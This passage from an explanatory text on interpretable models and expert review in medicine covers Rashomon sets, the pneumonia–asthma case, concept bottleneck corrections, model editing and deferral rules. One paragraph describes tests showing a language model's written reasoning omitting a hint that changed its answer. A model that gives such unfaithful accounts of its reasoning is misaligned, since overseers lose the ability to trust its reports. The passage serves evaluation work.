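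The second part of the argument rests on the Rashomon set. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the statistician Leo Breiman named this after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set as every model of a given class whose error on the training data is within a margin θ of the best model's error. For example, if the best decision tree gets 10 percent of training cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 11 percent wrong.

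Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large set is likely to include a simple model:

1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two defendants of the same age with the same record may behave differently, and no model that knows only those facts can be right about both.
2. Noise hurts complex models. A very flexible model fits the accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases, so the developer has to restrict the search to simpler models.
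3. Among simpler models, a larger share is nearly as good as the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measures this share, called the Rashomon ratio, on 19 datasets and finds that it falls as decision trees and linear models become more complex.
4. Simple functions can approximate complex ones. A wiggly risk curve usually has a smoother curve close to it, so a set large enough to hold the wiggly curve and its neighbours probably holds the smoother one too.

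Semenova and colleagues also suggest running several standard methods on the dataset as an easy check. If the methods score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth trying to build an interpretable model.

The argument gives a reason to expect a simple model, but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular hospital's data. The fourth step can fail if the available simple models approximate the complex ones poorly. The choice of θ also matters for override. Even a drop of one percentage point, from 95 to 94 percent accuracy, gives the expert a fifth more errors to catch.

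Another advantage of a large Rashomon set is that experts can choose from it. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all the near-optimal small decision trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. Physicians who distrust a variable in one tree could look for another that performs about as well without it.

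### The pneumonia case

The standard example of a readable model exposing a dangerous error comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate program, which learned readable rules, produced a surprising one: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

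Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for patients with pneumonia, but the model had learned a rule that asthma lowered their risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, the researchers asked doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model learned that they did well, but not that intensive care was the reason. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, the hospital would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept such patients alive.

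The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, so a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

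This choice sacrificed some accuracy. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the other, the difference was about 0.02.

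Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients, to see whether they could avoid this loss. They used additive models, which fit a risk curve for each variable and add up the values from the curves. An extended version, GA2M, also includes a few terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a much larger dataset, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

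| Model | Type | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Interpretable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | Interpretable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best interpretable model beat both opaque ones on pneumonia and practically tied with the better one on readmission. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the developers could see this in its asthma graph and could set that term to zero. Other graphs showed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason.

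An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the asthma error. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. Removing the pattern could lower the measured AUC while making the model safer. The reliability of the accuracy figure a in the override formula therefore depends on the records used to measure it.

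The case is weaker evidence about override itself. The people who found the error were developers and doctors reviewing a whole model before anyone used it, and the rule was odd enough that a lay person would have questioned it. They could have missed a wrong but plausible rule. The case also doesn't show how often a clinician would spot a wrong prediction for a single patient during a busy shift. The readmission model is also too large for anyone to read in full. It has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sort them by how much each adds to a given patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the top two terms were 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year.

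### Recent accuracy gaps on tables of data

In recent comparisons on data that fit in a table, such as test results and criminal records, interpretable models had AUCs between 0 and about 0.03 lower than opaque models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) used public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and wine quality. Its four opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves (splines) and 0.883 for a linear model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the additive and opaque models to interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Their additive model had no terms for pairs of variables, and adding them might have closed part of the gap.

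The gap was larger in a hospital study. Nurses at Johns Hopkins score each patient's risk of falling with a checklist whose points came from clinical evidence and judgement. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, kept the checklist's form but had a computer choose the points and add some facts from the patient's record. They required, for instance, that an older age group never score fewer points than a younger one. The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91. XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, reached 0.94.

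XGBoost's 0.03 advantage may overstate its value. Fewer than 1 percent of patients fell, so the researchers mostly defined "high risk" by how many intensive precautions a patient had received, such as bed alarms or constant observation. The advantage may therefore come partly from better predicting what nurses do. As with asthma, staff decisions shaped the data. The revised checklist was also less affected than XGBoost by where the researchers set the cutoff for high risk.

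AUC cannot simply replace *a* in the override formula, because the share of correct outputs also depends on the cut-off for action. On a ward, a higher AUC can mean fewer false alarms. At a cut-off of 6 points, the old and new versions of the checklist both flagged 95 percent of high-risk patients, but the share of low-risk patients flagged by mistake fell from 46 to 33 percent.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of opaque model, have strengthened the case against her. They are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so that they can predict a missing column in a new table from example rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's report on one such model, gives it an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, of 1866 on a public benchmark of 51 datasets, compared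 with 1394 for CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. That gap means the new model should do better than CatBoost in about 94 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

CatBoost in turn usually beats the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues built. The ratings in *TabArena* (2025) imply that it beats EBM in about three contests out of four. In *TabAbax* (2026), which compares 99 methods, the best version of EBM wins about 35 percent of its contests.

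But these contests show only how often one method beats another, and the margin may be tiny. The benchmark measures the margin by improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. EBM's improvability in the 99-method comparison is about 16 percent. If we take error to mean the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.916 where an EBM had 0.900, a gap close to the one Selbæk and Hammer found. This gap overstates the lead of any single rival, because the best method varies by dataset.

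The new networks do not always perform best in medicine either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on clinical data. TabPFN-3 did better on small datasets for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but worse on two intensive-care databases, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other. For another small heart disease dataset, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) cites an AUC of 0.898 for EBM and 0.851 for XGBoost. Those figures come from the EBM software's documentation, and Liyanage and Thayasivam got 0.887 when they trained an EBM themselves.

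Rudin's claim that complex networks cannot outperform interpretable models on noisy tabular data no longer holds. Her more modest claim, that an interpretable model is usually nearly as accurate, still fits most of these results. A hospital can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to publish the accuracy of an interpretable alternative.

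### Images, text and the work of building a readable model

Rudin's argument is weakest for raw data such as images and text. The Rashomon argument depends on noise in the data, and Rudin (2025) accepts that there is little noise in recognising what a picture shows, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She also acknowledges that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. A short list of rules about the brightness of individual pixels would be neither accurate nor readable, so the radiologists at Urbanside could not have replaced their nodule detector with a rule list like the one for Broward County.

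She proposes building interpretability into the network itself. Her networks classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training images, and then adding up the similarities. She reported in her original paper that these were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for a task as different as finding a three-millimetre nodule among hundreds of similar circles. The next section covers models that base their predictions on parts and concepts.

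Interpretable models also take more work. Finding the best short rule list or points system is a much harder computing problem than training an ordinary model, although the program behind the Broward County list found it in under a minute. Experts have to decide which variables make sense and which constraints the model should satisfy. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians first had to sort 30 fall precautions into routine and intensive ones. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a points system by hand before turning to an algorithm. Expert input can also reduce accuracy. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the ages and test results in their pneumonia model with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

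Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting, and that the work can lead to better predictions. She worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. The algorithms the team tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. An opaque model trained on the corrected data might have improved as well, so the example supports using a readable model during development more than it supports deploying one.

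A different objection is that people can know a model is reliable without seeing inside it. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can trust opaque software that turns radio telescope data into pictures of black holes if other methods provide independent checks on its results. They compare this to how scientists came to trust instruments without fully understanding them.

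This condition separates good uses of opaque models in hospitals from bad ones. Biopsies can independently check a nodule detector because their results do not depend on what the detector marked. The pneumonia records provided no such check because the same intensive care had affected both the training and test data. The case for an interpretable model is therefore strongest where past decisions have influenced the recorded outcomes, as they also do in bail and fall prevention.

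### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A hospital that chooses an opaque model may want to know how far to trust the explanations that come with it. One common test is to alter the inputs listed as important in an explanation and check whether the model's output changes as expected. Selbæk and Hammer propose checking whether someone can rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone, which should be possible if the explanation really describes how the model uses its inputs.

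Selbæk and Hammer tried this on four popular explanation methods. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, such as age and blood pressure. LIME fits a simple linear formula around a single case. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects draw one curve for each variable. Selbæk and Hammer turned every explanation into a set of curves, added up the curves' values for cases the explanation had not covered, and compared the totals with the model's outputs.

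On 13 real datasets, SHAP reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the outputs, the two curve methods 70 to 71 percent, and LIME 54 percent. As a control, the values on each curve were shuffled, which kept the sizes of the effects the same but matched them to the wrong ages or blood pressures. Predictions rebuilt from the shuffled curves were worse than always guessing the model's average output, which confirms that the test responds to what an explanation contains.

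Much of the missing 20 percent or more probably comes from interactions between variables, which single-variable curves cannot express. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the variables are independent, explaining a complex model with one curve per variable loses as much as fitting an additive model instead. The opaque model is still more accurate because it uses the interactions, but the expert cannot see them in the curves and may overrule the model in the cases where they matter.

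SHAP can look more faithful to the model than it is. Its contributions for each patient always add up to the model's output, which may reassure a clinician who checks the sum, but invented contributions could add up to the same total.

Some standard measures of explanation quality are unreliable too. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the infidelity measure failed to detect the shuffled curves, and two others, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. A hospital that receives a faithfulness score from a vendor should therefore ask how the same measure scores an explanation known to be wrong.

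The rebuilding test needs explanations that work as numerical functions, so it cannot assess the reasoning that a language model writes out in prose. Researchers can test that reasoning by changing the question. Suppose a model reads a case and answers pneumonia. They add a note that a senior colleague suspects heart failure, and the answer changes to heart failure. If the written reasoning never mentions the note, it has left out what changed the answer. Researchers can also alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same however badly they garble the step, the model probably did not depend on it. Passing either test gives only limited reassurance, because reasoning that reports the influence of one hint may still leave out another influence.

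### Comparing the two models with an expert in place

The model with the higher accuracy is not always the better choice once an expert reviews its outputs. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that is 95 percent accurate and an interpretable one that is 93 percent accurate. Its physicians wrongly overturn 2 percent of right answers with either model. They catch 30 percent of the opaque model's errors, and 50 percent of the interpretable model's because they can follow its reasoning. By the formula from the previous section:

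opaque: 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.946

interpretable: 0.93 + 0.50 × 0.07 − 0.02 × 0.93 = 0.9464

With physician review, both models give about 94.6 percent accuracy. The interpretable model is the better choice here only if it raises the share of errors physicians catch from 30 percent to at least just over 49 percent, and at 50 percent it is barely ahead. Over 1,000 cases, the interpretable model makes 70 errors and physicians catch 35, while the opaque model makes 50 and they catch 15, so 35 of the model's errors get through either way.

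The required catch rate depends heavily on the accuracy gap. With the same opaque model and the same 2 percent of false overrides, an interpretable model needs these catch rates to draw level:

| Accuracy of the interpretable model | Errors per 1,000 cases | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 30% |
| 94% | 60 | 41% |
| 93% | 70 | 49% |
| 92% | 80 | 56% |
| 90% | 100 | 64% |

When the two models are equally accurate, as on the pneumonia data, any increase in the catch rate is a gain. If the interpretable model were five points less accurate, the physicians would have to catch nearly two in three of its errors to make up the difference. Experiments on whether seeing a model's reasoning raises the catch rate have had mixed results, which a later section describes.

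The false-override rate can matter even more. If physicians who understand the interpretable model wrongly overturn only 1 percent of its right answers, the required catch rate falls from 49 to 36 percent. If they overturn 3 percent, perhaps because a readable model gives them more reasons to disagree, the required rate rises to 63 percent. A hospital that measures only how many errors its physicians catch could therefore choose the wrong model.

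It should also compare both options with the opaque model on its own. In this example, that model alone is right 95 percent of the time, which is better than either combination. To beat 95 percent, physicians reviewing the interpretable model would have to catch about 55 percent of its errors while still overturning no more than 2 percent of its right answers.

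## Models whose reasoning an expert can correct

A rule list cannot interpret images such as X-rays, so hospitals that want AI to do this have to use neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides such a network into two steps so that an expert can check the result of the first. The first step turns the image into a list of named findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second step computes the answer from those findings alone. If a radiologist sees that a finding is wrong, she can correct it and the model recalculates its answer.

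Researchers call the findings "concepts". The list is a bottleneck because it is supposed to be the second step's only source of information about the image.

### How a correction changes the answer

The first step, g, takes the image x and produces the findings g(x). The second step, f, turns the findings into the answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

Suppose a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 with this invented formula, in which each finding has a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (present):

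severity = 0.1 + 1.2 × narrowing + 1.0 × bone spur + 0.5 × calcification

For one X-ray, the first step gives narrowing 0.9, bone spur 0.8 and calcification 0.1. The severity is 0.1 + 1.08 + 0.80 + 0.05 = 2.03, or grade 2. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.23, or grade 1.

The severity changes by the finding's weight multiplied by the size of its error, here 1.0 × 0.8. Setting calcification to 0 would have changed it by only 0.05. The radiologist only had to judge whether the spur was real, not work out the grade herself. Correcting findings is most useful when they are easier to judge than the answer, as when someone can see that a bird has black wings but cannot name the species.

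### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays labelled for 10 findings and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled for 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Knee error in the table is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the radiologists' grade that weights large errors more heavily.

| Model | Knee error (grades) | Birds misidentified |
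|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it reduced accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. In a further test, the researchers trained the models with each bird species always against the same kind of background, then switched the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the best bottleneck models misidentified 48.2 percent.

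To simulate an expert, the researchers replaced the model's findings with the recorded true ones. On the knee task, correcting two findings cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, accuracy didn't rise much until several attributes had been corrected, partly because the researchers chose them in random order. The model whose steps were trained separately gained the most from a full set of corrections, because its second step had learned from true findings.

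Knee grading suits this design unusually well, since radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. The bird results are also optimistic, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A "correction" therefore described the typical member of the species, which did not always match the bird in the photograph. In both tasks, a computer with access to the right values made the corrections.

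### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images using a bottleneck model. Seven adjusted the model's findings, 93 times in all. The findings mostly became more accurate, but the diagnoses hardly did. Participants who made adjustments were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none.

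Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the findings differently from the doctors, so a doctor could correct the finding she considered decisive and see no effect. Nearly half of the adjustments were experiments to see how the model would respond. The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. In a larger study of 104 people playing blackjack, seeing a model's findings improved play, but people who also corrected the findings did not play significantly better than those who only saw them.

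Experts also make mistakes about findings. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied this with pictures of two kinds of fictional robot, for which they could set the true rule themselves. An ordinary network classified 88 percent of the robots correctly. The bottleneck model's accuracy depended on who corrected it and how often:

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
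|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it made only one correction, to the finding most likely to change the answer. Further corrections did more harm than good because the expert also replaced right findings with wrong ones. The language model was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the finding that most often needed correcting. A hospital would therefore have to measure its experts' accuracy on each finding, because experts who are accurate on average could still be weak on the one that matters most.

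### Choosing which finding to check

No radiologist has time to check a hundred findings per image. One way to choose which to check is to estimate how much each check would change the answer. In the knee example, if the scores are reliable probabilities, a check has an 80 percent chance of confirming the spur, which would raise the severity by 0.2, and a 20 percent chance of ruling it out, which would lower the severity by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.22 for narrowing and 0.09 for calcification, so the radiologist should check the spur first, although narrowing has the larger weight.

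In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose which findings to pass to a person. For one photograph of a sparrow, it passed on five of 112 attributes, including the underparts, which grass partly hid. With the person's answers, it correctly identified the species, which it would otherwise have got wrong. But passing attributes on did not help when the people judged them unreliably.

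Both methods miss confident errors. If the model gives a score of 0.99 to a spur that does not exist, neither method will flag it for an expert to check. The interface should therefore let experts correct any finding, including those that were not flagged.

### The cost of labelling findings

Someone has to label the findings in the training images, and a model that uses ten findings needs ten labels per image in addition to the diagnosis. In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), two specialists independently recorded six kinds of finding in a set of breast ultrasound images, and a third settled their disagreements.

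Developers can train correctable models without labeling the findings in every image. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes cancer-imaging models trained with findings labeled for only 10 percent of the data. Perfect corrections to the findings raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by 0.011 for masses, so the value of correcting findings varies widely between tasks.

Other recent models express the findings in sentences that an expert can edit. In *NeRD* (2026), an average of 2.26 simulated corrections to the written reasoning about a skin lesion raised accuracy from 80.76 to 85.82 percent. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one finding to an image's caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the categories that the model most often got wrong. Both tests overstate the benefit of correction. *NeRD* corrected only cases with a wrong diagnosis, so its corrections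 could not make a correct diagnosis wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* took each added finding from the true category, which gives away part of the answer.

The cheapest way to label the findings is with another AI system, but a model trained on those labels can become less accurate when experts correct it. In the robot study, the accuracy of the bottleneck model trained on machine-made labels fell from 71.9 to 53.6 percent when Skirzyński and colleagues set every finding to its true value.

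### Leakage

The cause of that fall was leakage, which means that the findings' scores carry information beyond the findings themselves. Suppose the first step gives a bone spur a score of 0.83. The exact decimal might also reflect how dense the patient's bones look, and the second step can learn to use that. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this form of leakage by comparing the score Ĉ with the true finding C. There is leakage if the score reveals more about the answer Y:

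I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about a different finding.

When the radiologist changes 0.83 to 1, she removes the extra information along with the error, so the model's answer may get worse even though the finding is now right. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by rounding the model's own scores to 0 or 1. The rounding changed no finding, yet accuracy fell about as much as it had with the true values. A hospital could run the same check without taking any of its experts' time. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead trains the model on findings shuffled between images. If the model still does better than guessing, it must be getting information by some route other than the findings.

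One fix is to pass only yes-or-no findings to the second step, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an ad hoc solution. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises extra information during training. The accuracy of models trained this way rose as each group of findings was corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage, because few lists of findings are complete. With only 22 attributes for the 200 bird species, a model without leakage was right 47.6 percent of the time, while one with a separate channel for other information was right 73.3 percent of the time. Training the second model to answer well when all its findings were correct kept it responsive to corrections. But the separate channel brings back part of the problem the bottleneck was meant to solve, because a radiologist could check every finding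 and still not know what else had influenced the answer.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Even without leakage, correcting only some findings can leave the model with inconsistent ones. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, using measurements, percentage changes and flags for whether a change crosses a threshold. If someone corrects a measurement but not the percentage calculated from it, the two contradict each other. When the researchers corrected findings in random order, performance fell below its starting level once they had changed more than two.

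Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found the same problem in bird models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's repair. They corrected 50 attributes in many random orders, and 91.2 percent of the orders included a point where the predictions were worse than with no corrections, counting even tiny losses. They then added a training penalty for every correction that increased the error, which reduced the share to 51.4 percent and the average worst loss by 92.6 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

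But a model can also appear safer to correct because it responds less to corrections, or because its predictions were worse to begin with. Lai and colleagues retested the penalty and found that it made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and that almost all of this loss was present before any correction. They also found that, in all 21 comparisons on breast ultrasound, training for the worst correction instead of the average one reduced harm but reduced the benefit even more.

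Evaluators therefore need to measure the share of errors that corrections fix and the share of right answers they spoil, which correspond to the catch rate and the false-override rate. Suppose corrections fix 60 percent of a model's errors but spoil 10 percent of its right answers. By the formula for joint accuracy, they improve a model that is less than about 86 percent accurate and harm a more accurate one.

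### Editing the model itself

If the same error keeps recurring, an expert may prefer to change the model. This is easiest with an additive model, whose formula is:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a fixed starting value and each f is one variable's curve. Because the terms are separate, an expert can delete or reshape one without changing the others, as the developers of the pneumonia model could with the asthma term.

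*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents an editor that lets physicians change a model's risk curves with a mouse. One physician used it on a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had a peak of risk at about 96°F that made no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed it out. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

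An edit like this affects every later patient in the range. If the physician raises the curve by 0.2 between 103 and 104°F, every child with a fever in that range scores 0.2 higher, whichever doctor is on duty. A mistaken edit affects just as many patients, and a test on old records may miss it, as such a test would have missed the asthma error.

Editing a model's weights can also reduce the benefit of correcting its findings. In the robot study, Skirzyński and colleagues set the weight for knees to zero, a plausible choice because both kinds of robot can have knees and the model detected them no better than chance. This raised accuracy before corrections. But knees were also the finding that experts most needed to correct, and the gain from correcting every finding fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

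For these reasons, a clinician treating a patient should be able to propose an edit but not apply it alone. The decision needs a specialist who can give a medical reason for the change, a data scientist who can test its effects, and someone with authority over the model to approve it. In the sepsis case, the physician made the edits after discussing them with three other researchers. Wang and colleagues' editing tool shows how each change affects accuracy overall and in subgroups. This matters because an edit aimed at the elderly, for example, will affect more women than men. The tool also records the reason for each edit, lets users undo it, and requires them to confirm every change before saving.

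Experts can also request a shape for one of the model's curves and let a computer refit the model. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), a user might require that risk never fall as blood pressure rises. The other curves then shift slightly to fit the data, so reviewers have to check those as well.

### Which kind of correction to use

| | Correcting a finding | Editing the model | Rejecting the answer |
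|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Checking one or more findings in each case | A joint review and tests for each edit | Working out the right answer without the model |
| Reach | One case | Every later case that the edited term affects | One case |
| Main risk | A true correction can still worsen the answer | A mistake repeats until someone notices it | The expert may replace a right answer with a wrong one |

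When the expert can point to a specific error, the natural place to start is correcting the finding. The hospital should record these corrections, because if radiologists keep deleting the same false bone spur, the developers need to retrain the first step. If the findings are right but the answers are repeatedly wrong for the same kind of patient, the fault is more likely in the second step, and editing that step may fix it.

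Experts still need the right to reject the final answer, because correcting the listed findings cannot add one that is missing. In the robot study, 40 percent of the test robots had a type of foot that was absent from the training pictures. With every listed finding corrected, the model was right about 77 percent of those robots and 92 percent of the others. Similarly, a physician who has checked every listed finding and still disagrees with the model may have noticed something that is not on the list.

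## Deciding which cases go to the expert

Whether deferral improves accuracy depends on which cases the system refers and how well the expert does on them.

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital sends an expert the 100 cases where the model's confidence is lowest. The model is right on 70 of those 100 and on 880 of the other 900.

| Expert's accuracy on the 100 referred cases | Right answers out of 1,000 | Final accuracy |
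|---|---|---|
| 65% | 880 + 65 = 945 | 94.5% |
| 70% | 880 + 70 = 950 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 880 + 80 = 960 | 96.0% |
| 100% | 880 + 100 = 980 | 98.0% |

The expert only has to be right on more than 70 percent of the referred cases to improve the result, even though the model is 95 percent accurate overall.

Referral also gives the expert fewer chances to overturn right answers. The expert in the earlier example has a catch rate of 50 percent and a false-override rate of 4 percent. By the formula for joint accuracy, this expert would lower accuracy to 93.7 percent by reviewing all 1,000 outputs, but raise it to 96.2 percent by reviewing only the 100 least certain. This assumes that the expert spots errors as easily in hard cases as in easy ones, which is doubtful.

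### Referring cases below a confidence threshold

The simplest rule is to refer a case when the model's confidence is too low. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, trace this approach to C. K. Chow, who worked out the best threshold. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost d. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore refer the case when

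1 − p > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d

If an error is five times as bad as a referral, the system refers every case in which the model is less than 80 percent confident. This rule requires the model's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. A hospital whose experts have time for only 100 cases can instead rank the cases by confidence and refer the lowest 100, as in the example.

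Chow's rule uses the same d for every case, as if the expert were equally good at all of them. A radiologist may do no better than the model on a blurred scan, but much better on a scan with an old surgical scar that confuses the model. With invented figures:

| Type of scan | Model right | Expert right | Chow's rule, 80% threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 70% | 60% | Refer | Keep |
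| Surgical scar | 85% | 95% | Keep | Refer |

### Learning from the expert's errors as well

Learning to defer addresses this by using the expert's record as well as the model's. The system refers a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the learning-to-defer problem. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) then showed how to train the model and the referral rule together, using past cases where the developers know both the true answer and the expert's decision.

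Their method treats "refer" as one more possible answer, alongside the diagnoses. The network gives each option a probability q, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training tries to minimise this loss:

loss = −log q(true diagnosis) − e · log q(refer)

Here e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. Every case raises the probability of its true diagnosis, and cases the expert got right also raise the probability of "refer".

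To see why this produces the right rule, suppose that for one type of scan the true diagnosis is A in 70 percent of cases and B in 30 percent, and that the expert is right in 80 percent. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities of A, B and "refer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80. "Refer" then has the highest probability, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert were right in only 60 percent of cases, A would have the highest probability and the system would diagnose the case itself.

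This result assumes plenty of data and a flexible enough network. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that when developers restrict the kind of model they use, training with this family of losses may not find a model that routes every case without error, even if one of that kind exists. Later methods also choose between several experts, which would let a hospital send some scans to a general radiologist and others to a chest specialist.

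### CoDoC, a referral rule for a model that nobody can change

Hospitals often cannot train a diagnostic model and its referral rule together, because regulators may require the model to stay fixed or its maker may not share the code. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) for this situation. It needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

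From these, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, and refers cases to the clinician in the range where the clinician does better. The hospital chooses how to weigh finding disease against avoiding false alarms. Screening data contain few cancers (one of CoDoC's American tests had only 26 for setting the rule), so the system smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a handful of unusual cases from determining the range.

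Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In English screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. CoDoC referred cases to that whole process. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
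|---|---|---|
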